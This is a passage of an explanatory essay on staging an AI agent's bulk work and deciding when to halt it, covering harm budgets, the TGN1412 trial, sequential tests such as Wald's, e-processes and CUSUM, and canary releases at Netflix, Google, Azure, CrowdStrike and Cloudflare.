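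The company first sets a budget, the total harm it will accept, and a tolerance, the acceptable probability of exceeding that budget. The harm is the difference between how users fared with the new version and how they would have fared with the old one, added up over everyone who received the new version. Since no user has both versions at once, the method estimates the difference from the comparison group.

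The method then divides the tolerance among the stages. With an overall tolerance of 5% and ten equal shares, each stage may have about a 0.5% chance of using up the remaining budget. The method starts with a rough estimate of how good the two versions are and updates it after each stage by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It then calculates how likely the total harm would be to exceed the budget if *m* more users received the new version. The next stage uses the largest *m* that keeps this probability within the stage's share, capped at half of the available users. If no number is safe enough, nobody else receives the new version at that stage.

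In some of the simulations, 500 users were available at each of ten stages, the budget was 500 points of harm, and the initial estimate was very vague. With a 5% tolerance split equally across the stages, the formula gives a first stage of 13 users. The second stage then grows to the maximum of 250 if these users do one point better on average than the comparison group, and to about 140 if they do one point worse.

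The last figure shows how this method differs from a stopping rule. Li, Mao and Bojinov wanted to expand a release as fast as the budget allowed, so the method keeps using the budget on a version that looks harmful. Someone whose agent has started to damage records would usually prefer to stop and fix the fault. But the idea of a budget also works well for agents, and the harm is often easier to measure because the original records show what the agent should have preserved.

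The method was cautious in most tests. Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated 5,000 releases for each of several patterns of outcomes. When the method was set to accept a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, about 1.2% of releases exceeded it, even when extreme outcomes were common or when each outcome could take only two values. In another test, based on group averages from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, one version of the method produced roughly the schedule the company's data scientists had chosen without an explicit budget.

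However, the method failed to control the risk when the new version became worse from stage to stage, because it predicts each stage from the earlier ones and so kept underestimating the harm to come. Later work has extended the general approach. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), for example, describes testing many new versions at once and giving the effective ones to larger and larger groups to limit the total loss. Changing conditions remain a problem, though. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), little formal work has been done on gradual releases of machine-learning models whose input data are themselves shifting.

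### The TGN1412 trial

Even a very small first stage offers little protection if the next one starts before any harm can appear. In March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. The drug had shown no detectable toxic effects in animal and laboratory studies.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is an account by the doctors who treated the men. The infusions were given 10 minutes apart. Five of the six men who received the drug developed a severe headache, after a median of 60 minutes (range 50 to 90), and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ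 support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

The drug harmed everyone who received it, so one volunteer would have been a large enough first stage. But the pauses between doses were too short. Even if the first man on the drug had developed a headache after only 50 minutes, at least three of the other five infusions would already have begun. Symptoms would have appeared within two hours in any of the six, so waiting that long after the first dose and then stopping would have spared the other five.

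The British medicines regulator blamed the drug and defended the design of the trial. In the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, objected that giving the drug to one volunteer at a time could have reduced the number of serious reactions. According to the Royal Statistical Society (2007), the health secretary appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which reported on 7 December 2006. The group recommended that first human trials give a new drug to one person at a time, with a period of observation between people.

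European guidance in 2007 recommended the same for high-risk drugs, with enough time between participants to notice a reaction. A 2017 revision recommended starting each group of participants with a single person on the active drug. The wait depends on how quickly the drug could do harm. Similarly, the pause after an agent's first stage should depend on how long its mistakes take to show. A database comparison can find a damaged record in seconds, but complaints about a wrong invoice may take weeks to arrive.

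### When the first targets are unlike the rest

How well a clean first stage predicts the later ones depends on how similar their targets are. Lists are rarely in random order, and if the customers with extensions all come last, the first three stages show no damage.

Putting the list in random order solves this problem and takes almost no effort for database records. Randomizing is harder when targets arrive over time. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that a software update released at a quiet hour may not reveal faults that appear only under heavy load. It also notes that the first group can be smaller when the requests are more alike.

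A random sample can miss a small group. Suppose the agent ruins every record from one country, which has 50 of the 10,000 customers. A random first stage of 100 records has about a 60% chance of including none of them. A stratified first stage avoids this by taking some records from every group. If the customers come from 20 countries, five records from each will reveal a fault that ruins all the records from any one country. But five clean records are only weak evidence against a fault that ruins some of a country's records, since the upper bound on that country's failure rate is still 45%.

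Stratifying also requires someone to know which differences matter. Sorting by country does not help much if the fault depends on whether a number has an extension and nobody has thought of that. Deliberately including some odd cases, such as the longest and shortest telephone numbers, can help. The longest would probably have extensions, so they would reveal this fault at once.

Another common choice is to start with the targets that are easiest to repair. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) contains a rubric for grading plans to introduce new access rules in an organisation. A plan can earn 35 of 100 points for starting with low-risk groups, such as test accounts and IT staff, and 25 for making each phase larger than the last. It loses 35 points if it puts high-impact groups first without a good reason.

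This order limits the damage from an obvious fault, but it biases the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 records are test accounts with tidy data, and the fault damages 0.1% of them and 2.2% of the real customers' records. The overall rate is still about 2%, but if the first 110 records are all test accounts, the chance of seeing the fault falls from 89% to 10%.

One solution is to treat the first real customers as a new first stage. After the test accounts, the agent would correct ten customer records, then 100, and so on. In this example, restarting adds only a pause or two. Similarly, Applied Clinical Trials reported that Duff's group called for added caution whenever a potentially high-risk drug reaches a distinct new population, even after the first human trial.

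Always testing in the same safe place also limits what can be learned. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe Google's system for judging partial releases. They considered having it recommend the locations where releases behaved best. But if users followed the recommendations, the system would collect less evidence about other locations, where a release might behave quite differently.

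If the first stage contains too many of one kind of target, its failure rate can sometimes be corrected afterwards. Li, Hays and colleagues weight each failure by its kind of task's share of real use divided by that kind's share of the test. For example, if test accounts make up half of the first stage but only a tenth of the whole list, a failure among them counts as 0.2 of a failure, and one among real customers counts as 1.8. This works only when the proportions are known, and it cannot correct for a group that the first stage left out.

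Random order does not help if the effect of an action depends on how many others came before it. For example, mail providers may block a sender after 10,000 emails but not after 100. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) discusses a similar problem with recommendation algorithms, whose effects can change as more users receive them. It recommends comparing results at several levels of exposure, including one where half of the traffic goes to the new version.

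A hidden condition that affects a whole run can also make a clean record misleading. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examine what an agent's repeated failures in tests prove about its ability to complete a dangerous task with several steps. Their results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test cannot confirm this assumption.

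In one example, every attempt in a run succeeds if a hidden condition holds, and fails otherwise. If the condition holds in one run out of ten, the chance that two steps in the same run both succeed is 10%, because they succeed or fail together. Testing each step separately and multiplying the two 10% success rates would give an estimate of only 1%.

The same thing can happen with harmless tasks. Suppose an agent looks up each customer's country code through an outside service, and on one day in ten the service returns wrong codes. If the agent corrects 1,000 records on a good day, all of them come out right, but together they test for this fault only once. Ten records on each of several days would be a better test.

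## Statistical rules for deciding when to stop

A rule that halts a run at the first damaged record is too strict for many tasks. If the owner of a customer list accepts one damaged record in a hundred, an agent that damages records at exactly that rate has a 63% chance of damaging at least one in a stage of 100. A better rule allows a few damaged records but halts a run that produces too many.

### Why repeated looks mislead

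One approach is to test the results periodically for statistical significance. An ordinary significance test calculates how often results at least as bad as those observed would occur by chance if nothing were wrong. It raises an alarm when that probability falls below a chosen level, usually 5%. At that level, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. Repeating the test after every stage and halting at the first alarm raises that rate, because a false alarm can occur at each test.

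*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for a comparison of two equally good treatments. The last column shows the stricter significance level that brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%.

| Number of looks | False alarms with a 5% level at each look | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
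| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Five looks at accumulating data produce one only 14% of the time, because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. With unlimited looks at the same level, a false alarm is certain.

Few researchers corrected for this at the time. In a survey of 40 cancer trials that Pocock reported, researchers had examined interim results in 33. Of the 38 trials for which a question about stopping rules was answered, 22 had none. Pocock also analysed data from a lymphoma trial as if the organisers had planned five looks. By the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one drug combination and 53% of those on the other. The difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it did not reach the 1.58% level that five looks require.

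Klim McPherson had published a similar table in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) write in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that the correction became normal practice only after better software appeared and American and European regulators endorsed it in guidance first published in 1998.

LaunchDarkly's *Product Updates* describe the same problem in software. The company sells a tool that monitors gradual releases, and its repeated checks could falsely indicate that a release had made things worse. LaunchDarkly switched to a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks. This made false alarms rarer but sometimes slowed the detection of real problems.

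### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the classic sequential test, which lets the user check the results after every observation. The user chooses a tolerable fault rate *p*₀, at which the run should continue, and an intolerable rate *p*₁, at which it should halt. The user also chooses *α*, the acceptable chance of a false halt when the true fault rate is *p*₀, and *β*, the acceptable chance of failing to halt when it is *p*₁.

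The test follows the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the intolerable rate divided by their probability at the tolerable rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each fault multiplies it by *p*₁/*p*₀, and each clean action multiplies it by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀). After every action, the user compares it with two boundaries:

- If the ratio is at least (1 − *β*)/*α*, halt the run.
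- If the ratio is at most *β*/(1 − *α*), declare the run safe.
- Otherwise, continue and check the next action.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* derives the upper boundary, *B*, from the probability of halting. Every series of results that ends in a halt is at least *B* times as probable at the intolerable rate as at the tolerable rate, so the total probability of halting is also at least *B* times as high. That total is 1 − *β* at the intolerable rate and *α* at the tolerable rate, so 1 − *β* is at least *B* × *α*. Setting *B* to (1 − *β*)/*α* therefore limits the rate of false halts to about the chosen level. The lower boundary follows in the same way.

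Suppose that a 1% fault rate is tolerable, a 5% fault rate is intolerable and both error rates are 5%. The boundaries for the likelihood ratio are then 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. Each fault multiplies the ratio by 5, and each clean action multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Two faults within the first eight actions push the ratio above 19 and halt the run. If there are no faults, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 72 actions, which clears the run.

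One fault cancels out about 39 clean actions. Later in the test, when clean actions have lowered the ratio, it takes three or four faults close together to cause a halt. The table shows how the test performs on average.

| True fault rate | Chance of a halt | Average number of actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 113 |
| 2.5% | 46% | 158 |
| 5% | 95% | 79 |

False halts are rarer than the chosen 5% because a fault usually pushes the ratio well past the boundary. A fixed-sample test would need 181 actions to keep both error rates below 5%, and would halt the run if five or more of them were faults.

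Wald and Wolfowitz (*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, 1948) proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average at either of the two chosen fault rates. The proof assumes independent observations and two exact alternatives. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's test can need more observations than a fixed-sample test when the fault rate is between the two. In the example, it still needs fewer on average at a fault rate of 2.5%, but it is almost equally likely to reach either verdict.

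How many observations a sequential test saves depends on its error rates. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) studied an idealised case in which evidence accumulates continuously. Wald's test needed 51% fewer observations than a fixed sample when both error rates were 5%, and 58% fewer when both were 1%. If the two error rates are very small and very unequal, the saving can almost vanish for either sound runs or faulty ones, whichever need more observations.

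*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes using Wald's test to check whether an update has made an AI agent worse. In its example, the agent should pass 90% of trials, and a pass rate of 80% would be unacceptable. If the agent still passes 90%, the test would need about 52 trials on average, roughly half as many as a fixed sample.

### A few planned looks

When someone checks the results only a few times, a group-sequential test is more convenient. It sets a stricter significance level at each check to keep the overall chance of a false halt at 5%. There are several ways to divide the 5% among the checks.

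Pocock's method uses the same significance level at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method, from 1979, is extremely strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. With five looks, its levels are about 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.8%, 2.3% and 4.1%. Lan and DeMets showed in 1983 how to spread the 5% false-positive risk over a trial using a function chosen beforehand, so researchers can change the number and timing of the looks.

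Medical statisticians came to favour cautious boundaries such as O'Brien–Fleming, according to Gluud and Thorlund. These boundaries make it hard for chance results in the first few patients to end a trial. With an agent, however, stopping early prevents the most damage, so it is often better to use Pocock's constant significance level or a rule that uses more of the 5% false-positive risk at the beginning.

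Both Pocock's method and O'Brien–Fleming assume roughly equal intervals between checks, but the stages of an agent's run usually grow. A simple solution is to give each check its own share of the 5%. The earlier plan for the 10,000 records has checks after 10, 110 and 1,110. If a fault rate of 1% is tolerable and each check gets a third of the 5%, the run should halt at two faults in the first 10 records, five in the first 110 or 20 in the first 1,110. Because faults come in whole numbers, the total chance of a false halt is about 2% rather than 5%.

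If the agent damages 5% of records, this rule halts the run at the first check 9% of the time and by the second check 66% of the time. Almost all the remaining runs halt at the third check. On average, the agent damages about 22 records, compared with 500 if it ran as a single batch.

The choice of test also depends on how the data arrive. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* notes that some tests work better with batches, such as one a day, and others with data that come in real time. Spotify uses group-sequential tests with the Lan–DeMets method for its own experiments.

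### Looking after every action

An e-process is a running score that is never negative. It lets someone check the results as often as they like and stop at any time, without planning either in advance. Under the definition in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), if the hypothesis being tested is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone stops.

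The likelihood ratio from Wald's test can be treated as the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that an agent's fault rate is at most 1%. Each fault multiplies the balance by 5, and each clean action shrinks it by about 4%. If the fault rate is exactly 1%, the game is fair, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

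Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability, then guarantees that the chance of the balance ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler. Halting the run when the balance reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false halt to at most 5%, however often someone checks the balance. In general, the threshold is 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable chance of a false halt. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that this works for any way of choosing when to stop because the balance cannot fall below zero.

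The gambler can split the dollar into several bets, for example on fault rates of 2%, 5% and 50%, instead of guessing a single intolerable rate. The combined balance is still an e-process. A very common fault makes the 50% bet grow quickly, while a rarer one makes the 2% bet grow slowly.

An e-process has two drawbacks compared with Wald's test. It has no lower boundary, so it never declares a run safe, and Ville's inequality does not limit how often it misses a fault. Its threshold of 1/*α* can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold is enough if the maximum length of the run is fixed in advance, as it is for a list of 10,000 records.

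The score can come from sources other than fault counts. *E-valuator* (2025), for example, applies e-processes to the scores that an automatic verifier gives an agent's steps.

### When a good agent goes wrong midway

Good early results make an e-process slow to react to later faults. After 500 clean actions, the gambler has about a billionth of a dollar left and would need 15 faults in a row to reach $20. Wald's test would have cleared the run after 72 actions and stopped checking.

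The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this problem. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954. It follows the same likelihood ratio but resets it to 1 whenever it would fall below 1. (Most descriptions use the logarithm, which resets to 0.) *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which is about radio signals, explains that without the reset, the evidence would have to climb back from its low point after a change, which would delay detection.

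CUSUM needs a higher threshold because a false alarm can start building at any point in the run. With a threshold of 19, an agent with a tolerable fault rate of 1% would trigger a false halt about once every 1,060 actions, or about nine times in 10,000 records. Raising the threshold to about 3,000 reduces the chance of any false halt during the run to roughly 5%.

If the agent handles 500 records perfectly and then damages 5% of later records, CUSUM halts the run after about 185 more records on average, by which time the agent has damaged about nine. The e-process, with the same 5% limit on false halts, takes about 590 more records, and the agent damages about 29.

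Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is close to the best possible rule when false alarms are rare. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) explains that this result compares rules with the same average time to a false alarm by their worst-case delay in detecting a fault. That measure excludes rules that react quickly to a fault at the start but very slowly to one after a long period of good results.

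The result also requires an accurate description of the data before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports how many tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) it took to detect that a model had started making things up. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM based on a poorly fitting bell-curve model took 41 tokens. A version that learned from data what to look for took 11 to 13, counting only the cases it caught.

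A developer who does not know the right threshold can find one by experiment. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of long conversations, the researchers ran CUSUM and other detectors on stretches in which nothing had changed, then chose the most sensitive threshold that kept false alarms within a set limit. A developer could do the same with logs of an agent's successful runs, provided that those runs resemble the work ahead.

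### Canary releases at Netflix

Netflix uses sequential tests on its canary releases, in which a small share of devices receives a new version of the software first. The company randomly assigns devices to the new or the current version, and results accumulate while customers are watching. If the new version performs worse, Netflix halts the release and restores the old one.

In 2022 a team led by Michael Lindon published a method for these tests and illustrated it with two case studies from the company. It can test whether a measurement has the same distribution under both versions, and it can test for stochastic order. For a delay, stochastic order would mean that the new version has at least as large a share of long waits as the old one, whatever length counts as long. Comparing whole distributions can reveal faults that don't show up in an average. For example, a new version might make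 most videos start slightly sooner and a few start much later. The method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole release, so engineers can monitor it continuously.

*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies a related test to data from a canary release in which each device had an even chance of receiving the new version. The measurement was play delay, the wait before a video starts. Correcting for known differences between devices made the test noticeably faster.

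Errors need a different test because their frequency changes with the time of day and the number of people watching. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents one based on how many errors come from each version. If two equally large groups have equally reliable software, each new error is equally likely to come from either group, even on a busy evening when there are more errors overall.

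How soon such a test catches a fault depends mainly on how severe the fault is. If the new version causes twice as many errors as the old one, an e-process designed for that difference, with a 5% limit on false halts, would halt the release after about 55 errors on average. If the new version causes only 10% more errors, even a test designed for that smaller difference would need about 2,600.

Later work by Lindon and Kallus extended these methods. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* presents a test for events such as crashes and customer support calls. The test is certain to eventually detect a lasting difference between the average rates. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) covers results that arrive late. A new version can change when results arrive as well as what they are,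 so the version that looks better after a day may look worse after a month. Lindon and Kallus argue that, when conditions keep changing, the purpose of continuous monitoring is to give a reliable account of the results so far, and that it does not justify stopping early and declaring one version the best.

An agent's owner could borrow the comparison group as well as the tests. The owner could process a random tenth of the records with an older, trusted method. Wrong data from an outside service would then affect both groups, so a difference between them would suggest that the agent was the cause.

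### Setting the error rates from costs

The 5% limits are only a convention. If a missed fault would do far more harm than a false halt, the limit on missed faults should be lower. Lowering it takes few extra checks. The table shows how many clean actions Wald's test needs to clear a run in the earlier example, with the false-halt rate kept at 5%.

| Missed-fault rate | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|
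| 5% | 72 |
| 1% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 167 |
| 0.01% | 223 |

Each tenfold reduction in the allowed chance of passing an agent with an intolerable fault rate adds about 56 clean actions to the test. Detecting rarer faults takes many more. If the tolerable rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, and the intolerable rate 0.5% instead of 5%, the test would need 734 clean actions instead of 72.

The best missed-fault rate depends on four quantities. Let *π* be the chance that the agent's method is faulty, *M* the harm if a faulty run continues to the end, and *s* the cost of checking one action. Let *d* be the average amount by which the logarithm of the likelihood ratio falls with each action of a sound agent, which is 0.0247 in the example. Missed faults then cost *πβM* per run on average. Checking a sound run takes about ln(1/*β*)/*d* actions when *β* is small, so these checks cost about (1 − *π*) × *s*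 × ln(1/*β*)/*d* on average. The sum of the two costs is lowest at

*β* = (1 − *π*)*s* / (*πMd*)

Suppose that one method in ten is faulty, a check costs 20 cents and a damaged record costs $20. A fault that damages 5% of 10,000 records then costs about $10,000. The lowest-cost missed-fault rate is about 0.7%, which requires about 120 clean actions to clear the run. Compared with a 5% rate, a 0.7% rate saves about $43 per run in missed faults and adds about $14 in checks.

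A similar calculation puts the best false-halt rate at about 3%, assuming that a false halt wastes $100 of someone's time and that each further action in a faulty run costs $1.20 on average (20 cents for the check and $1 in damage). A missed fault costs a hundred times as much as a false halt, but the best missed-fault rate is only about a quarter of the best false-halt rate. This is mainly because sound runs are nine times as common as faulty ones, so there are many more opportunities for a false halt.

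The chance of a fault is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. If only one method in a hundred were faulty, the best missed-fault rate would rise to about 8%. Records of earlier runs with similar methods can give a first estimate. For a new kind of task, it is safer to assume that faults are common, because the extra checks are a small burden compared with the damage from a missed fault.

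### What the guarantees assume

These calculations, like the earlier ones, assume a perfect check. If the check finds only half of the damaged records, a 5% fault rate looks like 2.5%, and Wald's test in the example would clear the run 54% of the time instead of 5%.

The calculations also assume that faults are independent. If a sound agent's faults always came in pairs, perhaps because one misread instruction affects two neighbouring records, its overall fault rate could still be 1%, but the chance of a false halt would rise from 3% to about 11%. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's limits on the two error rates still hold for dependent data if the likelihood ratio accounts for the dependence, although the formulas for the average number of observations do not.

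A stable baseline can be hard to find when the system keeps changing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists users' requests, the model, the sources it searches, its tools and its safety rules as parts of a deployed system that can change. An alarm shows only that something differs from the reference data, and the difference might be harmless. If the reference data already contain a fault, a test for change will not flag that fault.

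No stopping boundary limits the damage done before the results arrive, as in the TGN1412 trial. Pocock described the same problem in cancer trials, where a tumour can take weeks to respond and more patients enter the trial in the meantime.

The people in charge also have to follow the rule. If someone restarts a halted run with a fresh test but fixes nothing, a faulty agent gets another 5% chance of passing. Over three attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is about 14%. Checking separately for several kinds of fault raises the chance of a false halt in the same way, so LaunchDarkly also corrects for the number of measurements under test.

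### Acts that should halt a run without a test

Each of these rules requires a tolerable fault rate, and for some acts there is none. No owner would accept an agent that, in one action out of a hundred, deletes the live database, emails the customer list to a stranger or pays an unknown account. Such an act should halt the run the first time it happens. Wald's formula gives the same result, because a single fault makes the likelihood ratio infinite when the tolerable rate is zero.

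In the example, a single fault after 50 clean actions would leave the ratio at about 0.6, far below the boundary of 19, so the test would let the agent continue even if that fault was a leaked customer list. Counting every fault equally is reasonable for damaged telephone numbers, but the owner should first make a separate list of acts that halt the run at once.

Stopping the checks early is also risky when the harmful event is rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test of a language model once the model's score is precise enough. In nine settings, the tool avoided 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the overall conclusions stayed the same. Pilditch warns, however, that early stopping can miss a success at a dangerous task that the model manages in, for example, only 1% of attempts. When the measured success rate is below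 1%, the tool therefore multiplies its uncertainty estimate by five before deciding whether to stop.

For the same reason, a long record without leaks does not justify removing the immediate halt. By the rule of three, an agent that has taken 3,000 actions without a leak could still leak about ten times in the next 10,000.

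## What gradual software releases have prevented and missed

Software companies such as Netflix have years of experience with canary releases, in which a small group receives a new version first. According to Davidovič and Beyer, the name comes from John Scott Haldane's 1913 proposal to carry caged canaries into coal mines to detect dangerous gases. Several companies have published figures on the faults their canary releases caught. Others have explained outages in which a change skipped the stages or passed through them unnoticed.

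### How a canary release works

The first group, called the canary, is small so that a fault affects few people. Google gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it handles. Sending it only 5% of the traffic reduces the failures from 20% of all requests to 1%. But a rise of one percentage point on a chart of the whole service can look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to measure the canary separately, where the 20% failure rate is obvious.

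Gradual releases also need a comparison group that still runs the old version. Google considers it risky to compare the same machines before and after an update, because time is one of the biggest sources of change. If the update went out on a Monday, for example, the comparison would be between a weekend and a working day.

The comparison group should differ from the canary group only in its software. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes how CloudKitchens, a company that processes restaurant orders, does this. For each release, it starts fresh copies of a program, some running the new code and others the old code. Both groups have to be freshly started because a program that has just started uses memory differently from one that has run for days. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, gives the same advice and adds that the two groups should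 be the same size and receive the same kind of traffic.

The health measures should reflect harm to users. Google recommends no more than about a dozen, such as the share of failed requests and the response time. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users, and operators start to ignore the canary after too many false alarms. An early stage can rely on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and later stages can add subtler measures as the group grows.

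How long to wait depends on how fast the data arrive. Google's automatic canary service needs at least five minutes of data. Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 data points for each measure, which takes 50 minutes if the monitoring system records one a minute and more than four hours if it records one every five minutes. The measures also have to fit the waiting time. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the measure is errors per hour, errors from before the release can make a sound version look faulty.

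At the end of the wait, a program compares the two groups. If the canary group is clearly worse, the release system restores the old version, often without human approval. CloudKitchens rolls back soon after a check fails, but it waits longer before extending a release. At first, any failed check triggered a rollback, and unreliable measures caused many unnecessary rollbacks. The company now sorts its checks into three classes. A failure in the first class triggers a rollback, one in the second alerts an engineer, and one in the third is only logged until the check has proved reliable.

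### What the companies counted

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors software rollouts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which was carrying out more than 300 a day at the time. An update goes to a staging environment, a canary group and a pilot group, then to a lightly used region, and then to busier ones. Gandalf can halt the update at any point.

With so many rollouts under way, it is hard to tell which one caused a fault. Gandalf treats each fault as a vote against every component that the machine received shortly beforehand. Similar faults from before the update count in the component's favour. Gandalf also ignores a component if too many of the machines with the fault never received it. One analysis covers the hour before and after each update and takes about five minutes to produce a decision. A second covers 30 days and takes about three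 hours.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that host customers' work. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 92.4%, which would mean about 13 false alarms. Li, Cheng and colleagues also report a recall of 100%. Recall is normally the share of real faults that a monitor catches, but here 100% means that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so a missed minor fault would not have lowered it.

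Gandalf also evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments of updates to the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty component produced only generic timeout errors. It therefore caught 37 of 39 known faults, a recall of about 95%. The reported recall of 99.8% instead matches the share of approved deployments that turned out to be sound.

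In the data plane, the class of software with the 155 failures, Gandalf halted 99.2% of the updates it found suspicious before they reached production. This percentage excludes any faulty updates that Gandalf never suspected. Rollouts also took less than half as long as before, partly because automatic decisions replaced long email exchanges about approval.

Waze, the maker of a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this estimate but do not explain how Waze reached it.

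CloudKitchens blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, or about twelve a day. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, although canary releases rose by only 28%. The company attributes the difference to better checks. More faulty code or more false alarms could also have raised the count, and CloudKitchens does not publish its rate of false alarms. Staff classify a random sample of releases by hand, and a language model classifies the others.

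These companies counted the faults their canaries found, but none ran a randomised comparison, so we can't tell how much harm the canaries prevented. Without a canary, engineers might have noticed some of the faults within minutes, and others might never have affected a customer.

According to Davidovič and Beyer, Google's canary team considered measuring the effect of its service by ignoring some failed checks and letting those releases through. But the size of an outage depends on so many other things that the result would have been unclear. The team instead studied large outages that the service had not prevented, to see which ones an additional feature would have caught. It estimates that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Groups at Google that do not use the service have noticeably more of them, though these groups may differ in other ways too.

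The counts show that many faults survive testing and then appear in a small group under realistic conditions. CloudKitchens' earlier experience suggests that pauses achieve little without good checks. When the company ran all its order processing in one region, bad releases triggered well over 75% of its outages. It later spread the work over three regions and updated them an hour apart, so that engineers could stop a release after the first region. Many bad releases still reached the third region because nobody had noticed the faults.

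### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Some of the largest recent outages began with a change that went everywhere at once. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a new data file for recognising attacks. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

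CrowdStrike did release new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company treated the data files as a separate kind of update, designed to respond to new threats quickly. An automatic validator, which had a bug, checked these files, and they then went to customers without a canary stage.

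The program failed because the new data called for 21 inputs and the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how this mismatch had gone unnoticed since February. In the tests and in four earlier updates, the entry for the 21st input was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read that input. The July update was the first to require a specific value. CrowdStrike had cited the earlier successes as a reason to trust the new file, but none of them had tested the part that failed.

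A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, because affected computers crashed almost at once. If 1% of the 8.5 million devices had received the file first and the release had stopped there, about 85,000 would have been exposed. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and now releases updates to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each.

### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

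Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made the same distinction between software and data. New software went first to its own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. If something looked wrong, the system automatically restored the old version. Changes to configuration, the settings and data that the software uses, reached the whole network within seconds.

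Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that this speed was deliberate. Customers want new security rules to take effect immediately, and the system that delivers their settings also delivered Cloudflare's own. The company wanted to react to attackers just as quickly. It has since concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

The first outage, on 18 November, began with a change to database permissions. This made the database return duplicate rows to a program that lists the traits Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The traffic software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When a list with more than 200 arrived, the software failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

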